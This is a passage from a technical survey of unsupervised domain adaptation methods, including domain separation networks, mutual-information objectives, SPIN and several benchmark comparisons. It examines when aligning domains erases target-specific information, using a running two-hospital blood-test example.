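A few target labels can be enough to identify the right alignment when only a small number are plausible. The blood test has two plausible alignments, and each labelled patient indicates the right one with probability 95%. With three labelled patients, the majority is right 99.3% of the time.

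## Keeping private features and checking that information survives

An encoder that is told which domain an input comes from can still discard information. Other methods add a loss that is meant to rise when information disappears. This loss usually requires the network to reconstruct the input or keep the label predictable. The methods differ in where they keep the target's information and whether the classifier can use it.

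### Shared and private encoders

Bousmalis, Trigeorgis and colleagues (2016), in *Domain Separation Networks*, split the representation in two. A domain separation network (DSN) has one shared encoder for both domains and a private encoder for each. A decoder adds the shared and private codes together and reconstructs the image from the sum. The classifier reads only the shared code. Training minimises

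L = L_task + α · L_recon + β · L_difference + γ · L_similarity.

L_task is the classification loss on source labels. L_similarity matches the shared codes of the two domains using either DANN's discriminator or maximum mean discrepancy. The other two terms are new.

The reconstruction loss for an image with k pixels is

L_recon = (1/k) · Σ eᵢ² − ((1/k) · Σ eᵢ)²,

where eᵢ is the error at pixel i. Subtracting the second part lets the network reproduce the shape of an object without spending capacity on its absolute colour or intensity. As *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) points out, this removes the average error but does not make the loss indifferent to multiplying every pixel by a constant. If a reconstruction is too dark by the same amount everywhere, the loss is zero. Overall brightness can therefore vanish from both codes, even if it predicts the label in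 the target.

The difference loss is meant to keep the shared and private codes from containing the same information. For each domain, it multiplies every shared feature by every private feature, sums each product over the batch, squares the sums and adds them up. The loss is zero when the shared and private features are orthogonal.

Bousmalis and colleagues compared DSN with DANN on four tasks. The table gives target accuracy in percent, using DANN's discriminator as DSN's similarity loss.

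| Task | No adaptation | DANN | DSN | DSN without the difference loss | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 56.6 | 77.4 | 83.2 | 80.3 | 98.7 |
| Synthetic digits to SVHN | 86.7 | 90.3 | 91.2 | 89.2 | 92.4 |
| SVHN to MNIST | 59.2 | 70.7 | 82.7 | 80.5 | 99.5 |
| Synthetic to real traffic signs | 85.1 | 92.9 | 93.1 | 91.9 | 99.8 |

DSN beat DANN by 12 points from SVHN to MNIST but by only 0.2 on traffic signs. Removing the difference loss lowered DSN's accuracy by 1 to 3 points, which put it below DANN on two tasks. The team used labelled target examples to choose every method's settings, including 1,000 in the digit tasks, because they found no reliable way to choose them without labels.

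A fifth task shows that features can be good enough for predicting one label and poor for another. The source contained computer renderings of 11 objects on a black background, and the target contained photographs of the same objects in cluttered scenes. DSN identified every object correctly, and DANN identified 99.9% of them. But DSN's estimate of an object's orientation was off by 53 degrees on average, compared with 57 for DANN and 6 for a network trained on target labels. Without refitted classifiers, we can't tell whether the codes had lost the orientation or still contained it in a form the original classifier couldn't use.

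DSN is based on the assumption that the domains differ mainly in low-level properties such as noise, lighting and colour. On MNIST-M, decoding the shared code alone produced a clean digit resembling those in MNIST, and the background went into the private code. This division is right when the private code has nothing to do with the label. In the two-hospital example, however, the private code would hold the blood test, so the classifier would still have only the checklist and could not exceed 80% accuracy.

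### Why reconstruction is not enough

Johansson and colleagues showed that an invertible encoder has no excess target information loss, which is the theoretical case for reconstruction. But their result applies to the features the classifier uses, and in DSN the classifier uses only the shared code. Perfect reconstruction makes the shared and private codes invertible as a pair, so the shared code alone can still lose almost any information.

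Suppose every image has a shape and a style, each +1 or −1. Shape and style are independent and evenly split in both domains, and the label is the shape. The background colour reveals the domain, and the private code records it. The following encoders all allow perfect reconstruction, perfect source accuracy, identical distributions of shared codes across domains and a difference loss of zero.

| Shared code in the source | Shared code in the target | Private code in the target, besides the domain | Target accuracy, source-trained classifier | Target accuracy, best classifier on the shared code |
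|---|---|---|---|---|
| shape | shape | style | 100% | 100% |
| shape | style | shape | 50% | 50% |
| (shape, style) | (shape, style) | nothing | 100% | 100% |
| (shape, style) | (style, shape) | nothing | 50% | 100% |

In the second row, the label of every target image is in the private code, which the classifier is not given. This does not hinder the decoder, because the recorded domain identifies which code holds the shape.

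Orthogonality is also a weak constraint in other ways. If a shared feature c is −1, 0 or +1 equally often and a private feature equals c², their products sum to zero, although the shared feature completely determines the private one. A network can also reduce the loss, as written, by scaling its codes. Dividing every private code by 10 divides the loss by 100, and the decoder can make up for the change. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* prevents this by centring the codes and giving them all the same length. *Unsupervised Multi-Target Domain Adaptation* (2018) also argues that the orthogonality constraint may be too weak to remove redundancy, and objects that with many target domains, DSN's design would need a large dataset for each private encoder.

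A direct check is to fit separate classifiers to the shared code, the private code and both together. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* reports results for all three in its adaptation of DSN to skin images paired with annotations. The network learned to predict the diagnosis, but its reconstructions were no better than the reference. Successful classification therefore doesn't show that the reconstruction loss was effective.

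### Shrinking the private code

*Maximal Domain Independent Representations Improve Transfer Learning* (2023) keeps the private code small, so that almost everything the decoder needs has to pass through the shared code. It does this with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the usual form of such a penalty, the encoder outputs a mean m and a variance v for each private feature, draws the feature from the corresponding bell curve and pays

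½ · (m² + v − log v − 1).

The penalty is zero when m = 0 and v = 1 for every input, which makes the feature pure noise. Averaged over all inputs, the total penalty is at least the mutual information between the input and the private code, so a low penalty guarantees that the code holds little information about the input. To store a two-valued feature, the encoder could use m = +1 or −1 with v = 0.25. The decoder would read it correctly 97.7% of the time, and the penalty would be 0.82.

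In the example with shapes and styles, this penalty rules out the second row. Storing the shape in the private code adds a penalty of about 0.82, whereas moving it into the shared code adds none, because shapes and styles have the same distribution in both domains. At the extreme, the private code is a single bit identifying the domain. This setup is close to that of Stojanov and colleagues, whose decoder receives the shared features and one number for the domain.

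In the paper's synthetic tests, built from the image datasets Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, DSN could fail on the target while its reconstruction and orthogonality losses stayed low, so a developer could not have detected the failure from those losses. According to the paper, the shared code can also contain information that is useful only in the source, which weakens the adaptation too.

A smaller private code does not guarantee that the classifier uses the shared code correctly. The fourth row of the table has the smallest possible private code, yet its target accuracy is still 50%. Shrinking the private code has moved the hidden information into the shared code, but the classifier does not yet use it correctly. This is still progress, because a few target labels would now be enough to correct the classifier without retraining the encoder.

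### Rewarding information about the target

*Preserving Domain Private Representation via Mutual Information Maximization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces Domain Preservation Nets (DPN), which keep the target's own characteristics in the features that the classifier uses and have no private code. DPN minimises the source classification loss and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between source and target features, while maximising the mutual information between target images and their features.

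Mutual information is hard to calculate for images, so methods of this kind estimate it with a network M that scores pairs of an image x and a feature vector z. It rests on the inequality

I(X; Z) ≥ average of M(x, z) over true pairs − log(average of exp M(x, z) over shuffled pairs).

A true pair is an image with its own features, and a shuffled pair is an image with another image's features. If the features describe each image in detail, a scoring network can easily distinguish true pairs from shuffled ones, and the right-hand side is large. Training then changes the encoder's features to increase that value further.

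DPN uses one network to score the true pairs and another to score the shuffled ones. Its estimate settled at about 18, compared with 0.1 when a single network scored both. The higher estimate may not be more accurate, because the proof for two networks requires the second to score true pairs at least as highly, on average, as the first does, and the published algorithm doesn't enforce this. Without that constraint, the first network could give every pair a huge score and the second a tiny one, and the estimate would grow without limit even if the features contained no information.

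DPN reached 69.7% accuracy on Office-Home, compared with 57.6% for DANN and 67.3% for the best earlier method in the comparison. On Office-31 it reached 87.6%, against 82.2% for DANN. The mutual-information term probably accounts for only a small part of these gains. Every version of DPN also minimised the entropy of its target predictions, the loss that accounted for most of the gain in Kong and colleagues' experiments. Replacing the mutual-information estimator with an ordinary autoencoder lowered accuracy by 1.0 point on Office-31 and 0.7 on ImageCLEF. Accuracy also hardly changed when the term's weight varied from 0.0001 to 1, which would be odd if the term were essential. Removing matching lowered accuracy more than removing the mutual-information term did.

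Chen and colleagues also tested whether the preserved information helps in a third domain. They adapted a network from Amazon pictures to webcam images and applied it to DSLR photographs. During training, its accuracy on webcam and DSLR images rose almost in step, with a correlation of 0.99. But Bousmalis and colleagues had already noticed that the two collections show exactly the same backpacks in similar poses, so the DSLR photographs were not really an unknown domain.

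Feng, Xu and Tao (2019), in *Self Supervised Representation Learning From Multi Domain Data*, use mutual information constraints to learn from several domains without labels. The constraints encourage the network to extract what the domains share and preserve what is specific to each. The method uses both upper and lower bounds on mutual information, because training can safely reduce it only by minimizing an upper bound and increase it only by maximizing a lower bound.

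Mutual information measures how much information the features contain about the input, regardless of what that information concerns. At the target hospital, a patient's checklist and blood test together contain 1.78 bits. A source record contains only the checklist, which is 1 bit, so perfectly matched features can hold at most 1 bit in the target. Keeping the checklist, the blood test or the reversed blood test reaches that maximum. A loss that rewards mutual information therefore can't rank these three options, just as DANN's objective can't. A penalty on the private code can't either, because the code would have to hold the remaining 0.78 bits in each case.

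### Layers that stay domain-specific

The collaborative and adversarial network of Zhang and colleagues keeps domain-specific information in its early layers. Those layers detect corners, edges and other details, which often differ between domains and also help separate the classes. The method attaches a domain classifier to each block of layers. In the early blocks, the encoder lowers the domain classifier's loss, which makes the domains easier to tell apart. In the late blocks, the method reverses the gradient, as in DANN. It learns the weight of each block's loss during training, and the sign of that weight determines whether the block lowers or raises its domain classifier's loss.

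Both domains use the same encoder, so this needs no private networks. The early features feed into the prediction, but they must first pass through the late layers, where the adversarial loss can remove them.

A feature can identify the domain well without containing enough information about the target, contrary to what Zhang and colleagues reason, because identifying one of two domains takes at most one bit. In the two-hospital example, a feature that records only whether the patient had a blood test identifies the hospital perfectly but contains nothing about the result. The collaborative loss would be as low as possible even if the early layers had erased every result.

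Zhang and colleagues add a second signal by retraining the network on its own target predictions (pseudo-labels), starting with the most confident and gradually including more. If most of these pseudo-labels are right, retraining can teach the classifier what the surviving target features mean. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when the domains differ greatly and many pseudo-labels are wrong.

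### A round trip that must preserve the parameter

None of these losses requires the surviving information to concern the label. Jang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) add this requirement to training in *Information-Preserving Domain Transfer with Unlabeled Data in Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference*. Their method, SPIN, is for the setting that Elsemüller and colleagues studied, where a network trained on simulations must estimate the parameters behind real observations.

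SPIN keeps its posterior network q in the simulated domain and translates real data into that domain. The translator F makes simulated observations look real, and G does the reverse. To analyse a real observation x, SPIN computes G(x) and passes it to q, which returns a probability distribution over the parameter θ.

The ideal would be to train G so that G(x) reveals as much as possible about the true parameter of each real observation, but nobody knows those parameters. SPIN uses a detour. It takes a simulation with a known θ, translates it to the real domain with F and brings it back with G. The returned observation still has its original label, so training can check whether θ remains predictable:

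L_info = average of −log q(θ | G(F(x))).

Subtracting this loss, L_info, from the entropy of θ gives a lower bound on the mutual information between θ and the returned observation. In one benchmark, θ is spread evenly between 0 and 45, so its entropy is log 45, or 3.8 nats. If q narrows θ down to a tenth of that range and is always right, L_info is 1.5 nats, so the round trip has preserved at least 2.3 nats (3.3 bits) of information.

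Each training step has three updates.

1. The translators change to fool two discriminators, one for each domain, and to lower L_info. They also have to satisfy cycle consistency (an observation translated there and back should return to its starting point) and an identity loss that discourages needless changes. The posterior network is fixed during this update, so the translators can't lower L_info by changing how it reads its input.
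2. The discriminators learn to tell translated observations from genuine ones.
3. The posterior network learns from the original simulations and the returned ones, while the translators are fixed.

Cycle consistency already requires the observation to be recovered unchanged, but it weights all parts of the observation equally. A faint signal that determines the parameter may contribute almost nothing to the average error. L_info heavily penalizes losing that signal.

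### What the information loss added

Jang and colleagues tested SPIN on four problems, with 4,000 simulations and 4,000 unlabelled real observations for training in each.

- **Epidemic.** The network estimates infection and recovery rates from daily case counts. In the "real" data, also synthetic, 5% of weekend cases are reported on Monday.
- **Pendulum.** The simulated pendulum has no friction, and the "real" one, again synthetic, slows down. The parameters are its natural frequency and starting phase.
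- **Wind Tunnel.** The network estimates the position of a hatch from air-pressure measurements in a physical wind tunnel.
- **Light Tunnel.** The network estimates the red, green and blue intensities of a lamp, and the dimming caused by polarising filters, from photographs taken in a physical apparatus.

The table gives averages over five runs. The error is the root mean squared error of the estimate, so lower is better. The log density is the logarithm of the probability density the network assigned to the true parameter, so higher is better.

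| Problem | Measure | No adaptation | DANN | SPIN without L_info | SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | error | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.059 |
| | log density | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Pendulum | error | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| | log density | −50 | −57 | −8.3 | −4.3 |
| Wind Tunnel | error | 7.8 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| | log density | −43 | −27 | −27 | −10 |
| Light Tunnel | error | 66.2 | 47.6 | 40.4 | 35.3 |
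| | log density | −3,626 | −1,404 | −536 | −124 |

On Light Tunnel, replacing DANN with translation lowered the error by 7.2, and adding the information loss lowered it by another 5.1. On Wind Tunnel, the information loss left the error almost unchanged but greatly improved the density. SPIN did not help on the epidemic problem, where the simulator was nearly right and the unadapted network already did well. On the pendulum problem, Jang and colleagues varied the friction, and SPIN's advantage grew as the real pendulum differed more from the simulated one.

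The comparison with and without L_info doesn't isolate the effect of the translators, because the weight that switches off their loss also stops the posterior network from training on returned observations. That training could help by itself, since it adapts the network to the imperfections of translated data and makes its predictions on such data less confident. The Wind Tunnel result is consistent with this, because L_info leaves the error unchanged but reduces overconfidence. Switching off the two parts separately would show how much of the gain comes from translators that preserve more information.

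The densities are also still low in absolute terms. A network that spread its probability evenly over the permitted values, regardless of the data, would have a log density of −2.2 for the pendulum, −3.8 for the wind tunnel and −16.6 for the light tunnel, if the published densities are in the parameters' own units. SPIN's average is lower in each case. Its estimates are much closer to the truth than a blind guess, but for some observations it must concentrate its probability on wrong values, and these observations dominate the average.

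SPIN took about 10 to 15 times as long per training step as DANN, but analysing a new observation takes only a few milliseconds. Light Tunnel was the most sensitive to having very few unlabelled real observations, from which the discriminators can learn only a rough approximation of the real data distribution.

### What the round trip cannot check

Jang and colleagues prove that success on translated simulations carries over to real data if the translated simulations, paired with their original parameters, have the same joint distribution as real observations paired with their true parameters. L_info is an average over the simulated pairs, so under this condition it equals the loss on real data.

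Training can compare the observations in the two sets but not the parameters, because the real parameters are unknown. Suppose F turned a simulation with the hatch at h into a realistic observation with the hatch at 45 − h, and G reversed the change. Every round trip would recover the original observation, and the parameter would be as predictable as before. If all hatch positions were equally common, the discriminators would not detect the error either. But G would turn a real observation with the hatch at 10 into a simulation with the hatch at 35.

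SPIN's translators probably avoid this because each one mixes its input into its output, so it tends to make only small changes. Small changes are usually right when a simulation already resembles reality. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that approximating their condition poorly can worsen results on real data.

The condition also requires the parameters to have the same distribution in both domains. The epidemic and pendulum benchmarks satisfy this by design, since they use the same parameter values for the simulated and the "real" data. They therefore do not test what happens when the simulated parameters come from the wrong distribution, a case in which Elsemüller and colleagues found that matching can fail.

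Information that exists only in the target is also a problem, because the round trip starts from a source example that lacks it. In the two-hospital example, F has to generate a blood test result for every source patient. If F can draw random numbers, it can produce records with the right distribution in at least three ways, each with its own G.

| What F does with the checklist result s | What G returns | Does the round trip restore s? | Target accuracy |
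|---|---|---|---|
| keeps s and invents a test that agrees with it 77% of the time | the checklist | always | 80% |
| sets the test to s and redraws the checklist to agree with the test 77% of the time | the blood test | always | 95% |
| sets the test to −s and redraws the checklist in the same way | the reversed blood test | always | 5% |

L_info is the same in all three cases because the returned record always contains the original s. In the first case, G doesn't use the blood test at all. This doesn't affect the loss, because the invented results never contained any information about the disease that wasn't already in the checklist.

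SPIN's cycle-consistency loss includes a round trip that starts from target records. This round trip does detect missing information, because a source record can hold only one of the two results and F can't restore both. But the restored records contain the same number of errors in all three cases, and no target patient has a diagnosis, so the loss can't show which result was worth keeping.

Two things could distinguish them. One is adding the missing effect to the simulator, even roughly, so that the round trip has real information to preserve. Developers can often do this in physics, where someone may know that the pendulum has friction, but not when nobody knows what the extra feature means. The other is a small set of real observations with known parameters. RoPE and FRISBI, two methods that Jang and colleagues left out of their comparison, use such a set. For example, among 100 target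 patients with a diagnosis, the checklist and the blood test would disagree for about 23, and the blood test would be right for about 19 of them.

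## Comparisons across many datasets

Papers that propose an adaptation method usually report that it beats earlier ones. A fairer test is for one team to run every method with the same data, networks and rules for choosing settings. In such comparisons, aligning the domains has often done no better than training on the source labels alone.

### When the class proportions change

*RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 adaptation methods on 14 datasets of images, text and tables, including satellite photographs, tumour slides and hospital readmissions. These gave 56 pairs of source and target whose inputs differ in natural ways but whose class proportions are nearly the same. The team left each source unchanged and drew new class proportions for the target from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random shares that sum to 1. The distribution's parameters were α ·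 p(y), where p(y) is the original share of class y, and a smaller α gives more extreme draws.

For two equally common classes, this formula gives each share a standard deviation of 15 percentage points at α = 10 and 41 points at α = 0.5. If the shares differ by 41 points, the counting argument implies that the source and target errors of perfectly matched features must sum to at least 0.41. The team used 560 combinations of source and target and trained more than 30,000 models.

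When the proportions changed little, the adaptation methods often beat a model trained on the source alone. At α = 0.5, all the popular methods except Noisy Student, a form of self-training, fell below it. The problem is therefore not limited to DANN and CDAN. Garg and colleagues then added two corrections that work with almost any method:

1. Before each pass through the data, resample the source so that all classes are equally common, and do the same for the target, using the model's current predictions as labels.
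2. After training, multiply the predicted probability of each class by its estimated share of the target, and rescale the results to sum to 1.

For example, suppose the classifier gives "disease" a probability of 0.6, and we estimate from its predictions and known error rates on the source that 90% of target patients are sick. The corrected probability is 0.9 · 0.6 / (0.9 · 0.6 + 0.1 · 0.4), or 0.93.

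When proportions changed a lot, the corrections often added 2 to 10 points of accuracy, enough to put the adaptation methods ahead of the source-only model. When proportions stayed the same, the corrections changed accuracy by less than half a point. They also helped more than the class weights of Tachet des Combes and colleagues, whose versions of DANN and CDAN often stayed below the source-only model when the change was severe. With both corrections, CDAN was the best method overall for tables, and FixMatch, another self-training method, was the best for images. A source-only model with reweighted predictions was the best for text.

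The corrections fix only the class proportions. In the two-hospital example, an encoder that reverses the blood test still predicts disease for half the patients at each hospital, so neither step has anything to correct.

### Shifts that occur in practice

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight datasets with natural shifts, such as new hospitals, countries or camera locations. They tuned every method on labelled data from separate validation domains. The table shows performance on the target for the six datasets where they ran DANN, with higher numbers being better. SwAV is a contrastive pretraining method.

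| Dataset and measure | Source labels only | DANN | Noisy Student | SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photos (F1) | 32.2 | 31.9 | 32.1 | 29.0 |
| Land use from satellites (accuracy in worst region) | 34.8 | 34.6 | 37.8 | 36.3 |
| Tumour slides (accuracy) | 82.0 | 68.4 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| Wealth from satellites (worst correlation) | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Molecules (average precision) | 28.3 | 20.4 | 27.5 | – |
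| Product reviews (10th-percentile accuracy) | 54.2 | 53.3 | – | – |

DANN scored below ordinary training on all six, though by less than a point on three. The implementation is probably not at fault, because the same code beat ordinary training when adapting from photographs to sketches. On the tumour slides, DANN's accuracy on the source distribution also fell, from 90.6% to 86.9%, so losing target-specific information does not explain all of the damage. Results on the slides also varied between runs, with standard deviations of 7 to 9 points.

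For land use, Sagawa and colleagues also trained a network on the true labels of the target images that the unsupervised methods used without labels. Its accuracy in the worst region was 58.7%, 24 points higher than with source labels alone. The target images therefore contain information that none of the unsupervised methods used. Some of the gap may come from having more labels, so it does not measure how much of that information is specific to the target.

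### Training on the model's own predictions

Self-training uses a source-trained classifier to label target inputs, then trains a model on these pseudo-labels. It uses no discriminator, so nothing pushes the encoder to drop a feature for revealing the domain.

At the target hospital, the first classifier relies on the checklist, and its pseudo-labels are right for 80% of patients. Simply training on them teaches the new model nothing about the blood test, because every pseudo-label copies the checklist result, which the new model still receives as an input.

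Adding noise changes this. Suppose training replaces the checklist result with a coin flip for half of the patients, without marking which ones. The result the model receives then matches the pseudo-label for 75% of patients, while the blood test matches it for 77%, so when the two disagree, the blood test is the better predictor of the pseudo-label. A model that learns to follow the blood test is right 95% of the time on unaltered records, even though no labelled patient had the test.

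Like the earlier calculation from their agreement, this works only if the checklist and the blood test make independent errors.

In image tasks, random crops and colour changes can serve the same purpose as the coin flips, since they sometimes hide whatever the first classifier relied on. FixMatch predicts a label from a lightly altered image and trains the network to give a heavily altered version the same label. It updates its pseudo-labels in every batch, whereas Noisy Student trains each new model to convergence before replacing them. On the tumour slides, FixMatch reached 71.0% and Noisy Student 86.7%. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that updating the labels too quickly may be harmful. They also note that methods for altering inputs are much less developed for text and molecules, where self-training did not help.

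Pseudo-labels can also come from a second model that makes different mistakes. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Vision-Language Prior* (2026) combines a source-trained model with CLIP. Averaging their predictions beat CLIP by up to 7.2 points on most datasets, and the paper's full training method improved on the averaged predictions by another 6.2 points.

### Features that transfer without matching

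Contrastive pretraining creates two altered views of each unlabelled image, for instance by cropping or recolouring it. The encoder learns to give views of the same image similar features and views of different images dissimilar ones. A classifier then learns from the source labels. *Connect, Not Collapse* (Shen, Jones and colleagues, 2022) explains why this classifier can work on the target domain even when the domains remain easy to tell apart.

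Their simplest example has sketches of clocks and butterflies as the source and photographs of both as the target. Each pair of groups has a connection strength, the probability that two views of one image look like members of those groups:

- ρ for the same class and domain,
- α for the same class in different domains,
- β for different classes in the same domain,
- γ for different classes in different domains.

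The argument assumes that ρ is the largest and γ is the smallest. An altered clock photograph might resemble a clock sketch or a butterfly photograph, but it should rarely resemble a butterfly sketch.

With three features, the best encoder keeps three of four possible patterns, those with the largest eigenvalues of the matrix of connection strengths. One pattern is constant and always stays. The other three compete:

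| Pattern | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | + | + | − | − | ρ + β − α − γ |
| Class | + | − | + | − | ρ + α − β − γ |
| Mixed | + | − | − | + | ρ + γ − α − β |

If ρ, α, β and γ are in the ratio 13 : 5 : 5 : 2, the domain, class and mixed patterns have eigenvalues proportional to 11, 11 and 5, so the encoder drops the mixed pattern. The domain pattern is the same for every sketch, so a classifier trained on sketches relies on the class pattern, which is also right for every photograph. If the ratio is 13 : 2 : 6 : 4, the eigenvalues are proportional to 13, 5 and 9, and the encoder drops the class pattern. The classifier then uses the mixed pattern and gets every photograph wrong. Contrastive pretraining can therefore reverse labels just as DANN can, but only if the alterations connect the wrong groups.

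Shen and colleagues proved a similar result for many classes, under a simplified random model of the connections. They also constructed a case where altering source images cannot produce some of the target images. In that case, contrastive pretraining makes no errors, but one optimal solution to DANN's objective misclassifies a third of the target images.

Their measurements support the main idea. On DomainNet, a classifier misidentified the domain of 8% of images from the contrastive features and 14% from DANN's. The directions that separated the classes were almost at right angles to those that separated the domains, with an average cosine similarity below 0.02. Yet the accuracies in percent were similar to DANN's or better, with strong alterations of the training images for every method:

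| Data | Source labels only | DANN | Contrastive pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, 12 pairs | 37.7 | 45.8 | 44.9 |
| Living-17 | 63.3 | 71.3 | 75.1 |
| Entity-30 | 52.5 | 57.5 | 62.0 |
| STL-10 to CIFAR-10 | 57.4 | 55.2 | 75.4 |

Ratios of estimated connection strengths explained 78% of the variation in the gains across the 12 DomainNet pairs. The fit is close, but it uses two parameters fitted to only 12 points. In a more direct test, the team pretrained only on the images whose domain was easiest to identify, which probably do the least to connect the domains. Target accuracy was 4 to 16 percentage points lower than with random subsets of the same size.

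Contrastive pretraining could also let the classifier use the blood test. If each view of a target record shows either the checklist or the blood test, a positive checklist will often be paired with a positive test. The encoder then learns similar features for both, so the classifier can apply what it learned about the checklist to the test. As before, a noisy copy of the checklist would mislead the classifier.

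Choosing alterations also means assuming which features are irrelevant. Recolouring images trains the encoder to ignore colour, which helps when hospitals stain their slides differently. But if colour predicted the label only in the target domain, recolouring could remove the target-specific information that the method was supposed to keep.

Matching can still improve results when the features are already good. In *Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Time Series* (2022), adding a discriminator to contrastive learning raised the average score from 0.700 to 0.723. The discriminator alone scored 0.682, below the 0.690 achieved without adaptation.

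### Results with current pretrained models

Most of the networks in these comparisons are several generations old. Newer encoders were trained on far more data, and the choice of encoder often matters more than the adaptation method. *PAS* (2026) cites earlier evidence that modern pretraining, without access to the target, outperformed the leading adaptation methods. With a modern encoder, older adaptation methods also beat newer ones, but no method was best everywhere and some made results worse.

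*Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* reports results on six Office-31 tasks for networks with pretrained weights. Average accuracy is 72.0% for ordinary training, 73.5% for DANN and 71.1% for CDAN. DANN's small lead over ordinary training comes entirely from one task, where it improved accuracy from 43.2% to 52.8%.

For segmenting street scenes, *MC-PanDA++* (2026) compared encoders that received no target images. DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, generalised best. SigLIP2, which learned from images with text, was in the middle, and an encoder trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images was consistently weaker. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) continued training SigLIP2 without class labels. On the camera-trap photographs, F1 rose from 11.3 to 16.9, and using metadata to guide the training raised it to 21.4.

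Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026), in *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, studied text. They froze several language models and trained a small network on their outputs to recognise positive and negative reviews. On film reviews, adding DANN or other adaptation losses changed F1 by at most 0.006. On financial news, the effect of DANN depended on the language model:

| Frozen language model | Source labels only | DANN |
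|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.309 | 0.389 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.632 | 0.708 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.421 | 0.428 |
| FinBERT, pretrained on financial text | 0.902 | 0.796 |

The FinBERT result looks like a loss of target-specific information. FinBERT already represents financial language well, and DANN may have removed what distinguishes that language from product reviews. But the test set has only 93 examples, so the drop is roughly ten examples in a single run. FinBERT was frozen, so any loss occurred in the small network on top.

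The gain for the smallest model is also ambiguous. Labeling every example negative would score 0.28, close to the 0.309 the model scored before adaptation. Adaptation may mainly have corrected a bias towards negative predictions.

*Universal Domain Adaptation Benchmark for Time Series Data Representation* (Mussard, Pacheco and colleagues, 2025) tests six methods with four types of encoder on time series with classes that appear only in the target. On data from body-worn sensors, the adversarial method of You and colleagues had an H of 60.1% with a simple convolutional network and 32.3% with TSLANet, a newer design. The comparison includes no unadapted model, so we can't tell from it whether alignment helped. A follow-up, *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Source-Free Universal Domain Adaptation on Time Series Representations*, extends the tests to the pretrained models Mantis, MOMENT and Chronos.

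### How the settings were chosen

Every method has settings to choose, and many papers choose them using target labels that a real developer would not have. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) notes that all the rival methods in its comparison report their best accuracy as measured with those labels. *Selective Prediction Forgetting for Adaptation of Weakly Supervised Localization of Histology Images* (2026) calls the problem unresolved and uses a labelled validation set. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) objects that anyone with such labels could train on them instead, often with better results.

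This practice can hide the failure in the two-hospital example. Suppose half of all training runs use the blood test correctly and half reverse it. A researcher who picks the best of ten runs by target accuracy will report 95% in all but one of 1,024 cases, while a developer who trains only once can expect 50% on average.

In *SKADA-Bench*, Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) tuned each method without target labels. DANN raised accuracy from 85% to 90% on digits, from 77% to 79% on Office-31 and from 58% to 59% on Office-Home, but lowered it from 54% to 41% on recordings of brain activity. The methods still benefited somewhat from target labels, because the team used target accuracy across the real datasets to choose which label-free score to use for each method.

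The scores varied widely in how well they correlated with accuracy. The confidence of target predictions had almost no correlation, while the best score, circular validation, had a correlation of 0.71. Circular validation adapts a model to the target, treats its predictions as labels, adapts back to the source and checks the result against the true source labels. It can miss an error if the first adaptation swaps two classes and the second swaps them back.

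*XPASS-Vis* (2026), a study of how people rate images, sets the training schedule of DANN and CDAN to keep the discriminator's accuracy near 50%. This selects for invariance, whether or not the features still predict the label.

Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, measured how much accuracy is lost on brain scans and chest X-rays when models are chosen without target labels. Their candidates were snapshots from ten adaptation algorithms at three strengths of matching. Choosing with target labels gave 90.8% accuracy, and the best existing label-free score gave 81.5%. Their own method, which picks the snapshot that agrees most with a consensus of the others, reached 84.5%. It uses the same idea as Kharuk's comparison of training runs, and both can fail when models share errors. The 90.8% is somewhat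 inflated because the same images were used to choose the best snapshot and to score it. The candidates also included no unadapted model.

Differences of this size can easily outweigh the difference between two methods, and so can an outdated baseline. *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (2025) reran DANN on Office-Home and got 63.1%, which is 5.5 points above the usual published figure and close to CDAN's published 63.8%. Another method, SRT-S, scored 13 points below its published result.

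Image alterations can have an even larger effect. In Shen and colleagues' DomainNet tests, DANN with strong alterations beat ordinary training with standard ones by 19 points. Giving ordinary training the same strong alterations accounted for 11 of those points.

### Isolating the loss of target-specific information

Losing target-specific information would barely change the average score on most standard benchmarks. Their tasks usually involve the same objects in different styles, and few are known to contain a feature that predicts the label only in the target. If one task in twelve had such a feature and a method lost 15 points on that task by erasing it, the average would fall by only 1.25 points.

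A suitable benchmark would add a feature found only in the target domain and let the designers control how it relates to the label. In *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) recommend using synthetic images to change one factor at a time and identify what causes a failure. Synthetic features would also reduce the risk that a pretrained encoder had already learned what they mean.

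Several versions are necessary, because each reveals a different error. The table uses the numbers of the two-hospital example.

| Target-only feature | Best possible accuracy | Error to detect | Accuracy after that error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the label | 80% | relying on the feature | 50% |
| Matches the label for 95% of patients | 95% | erasing the feature | 80% |
| Matches the opposite label for 95% | 95% | assuming that positive means disease | 5% |
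| Copies the checklist for 77% | 80% | trusting its agreement with the checklist | 66% |

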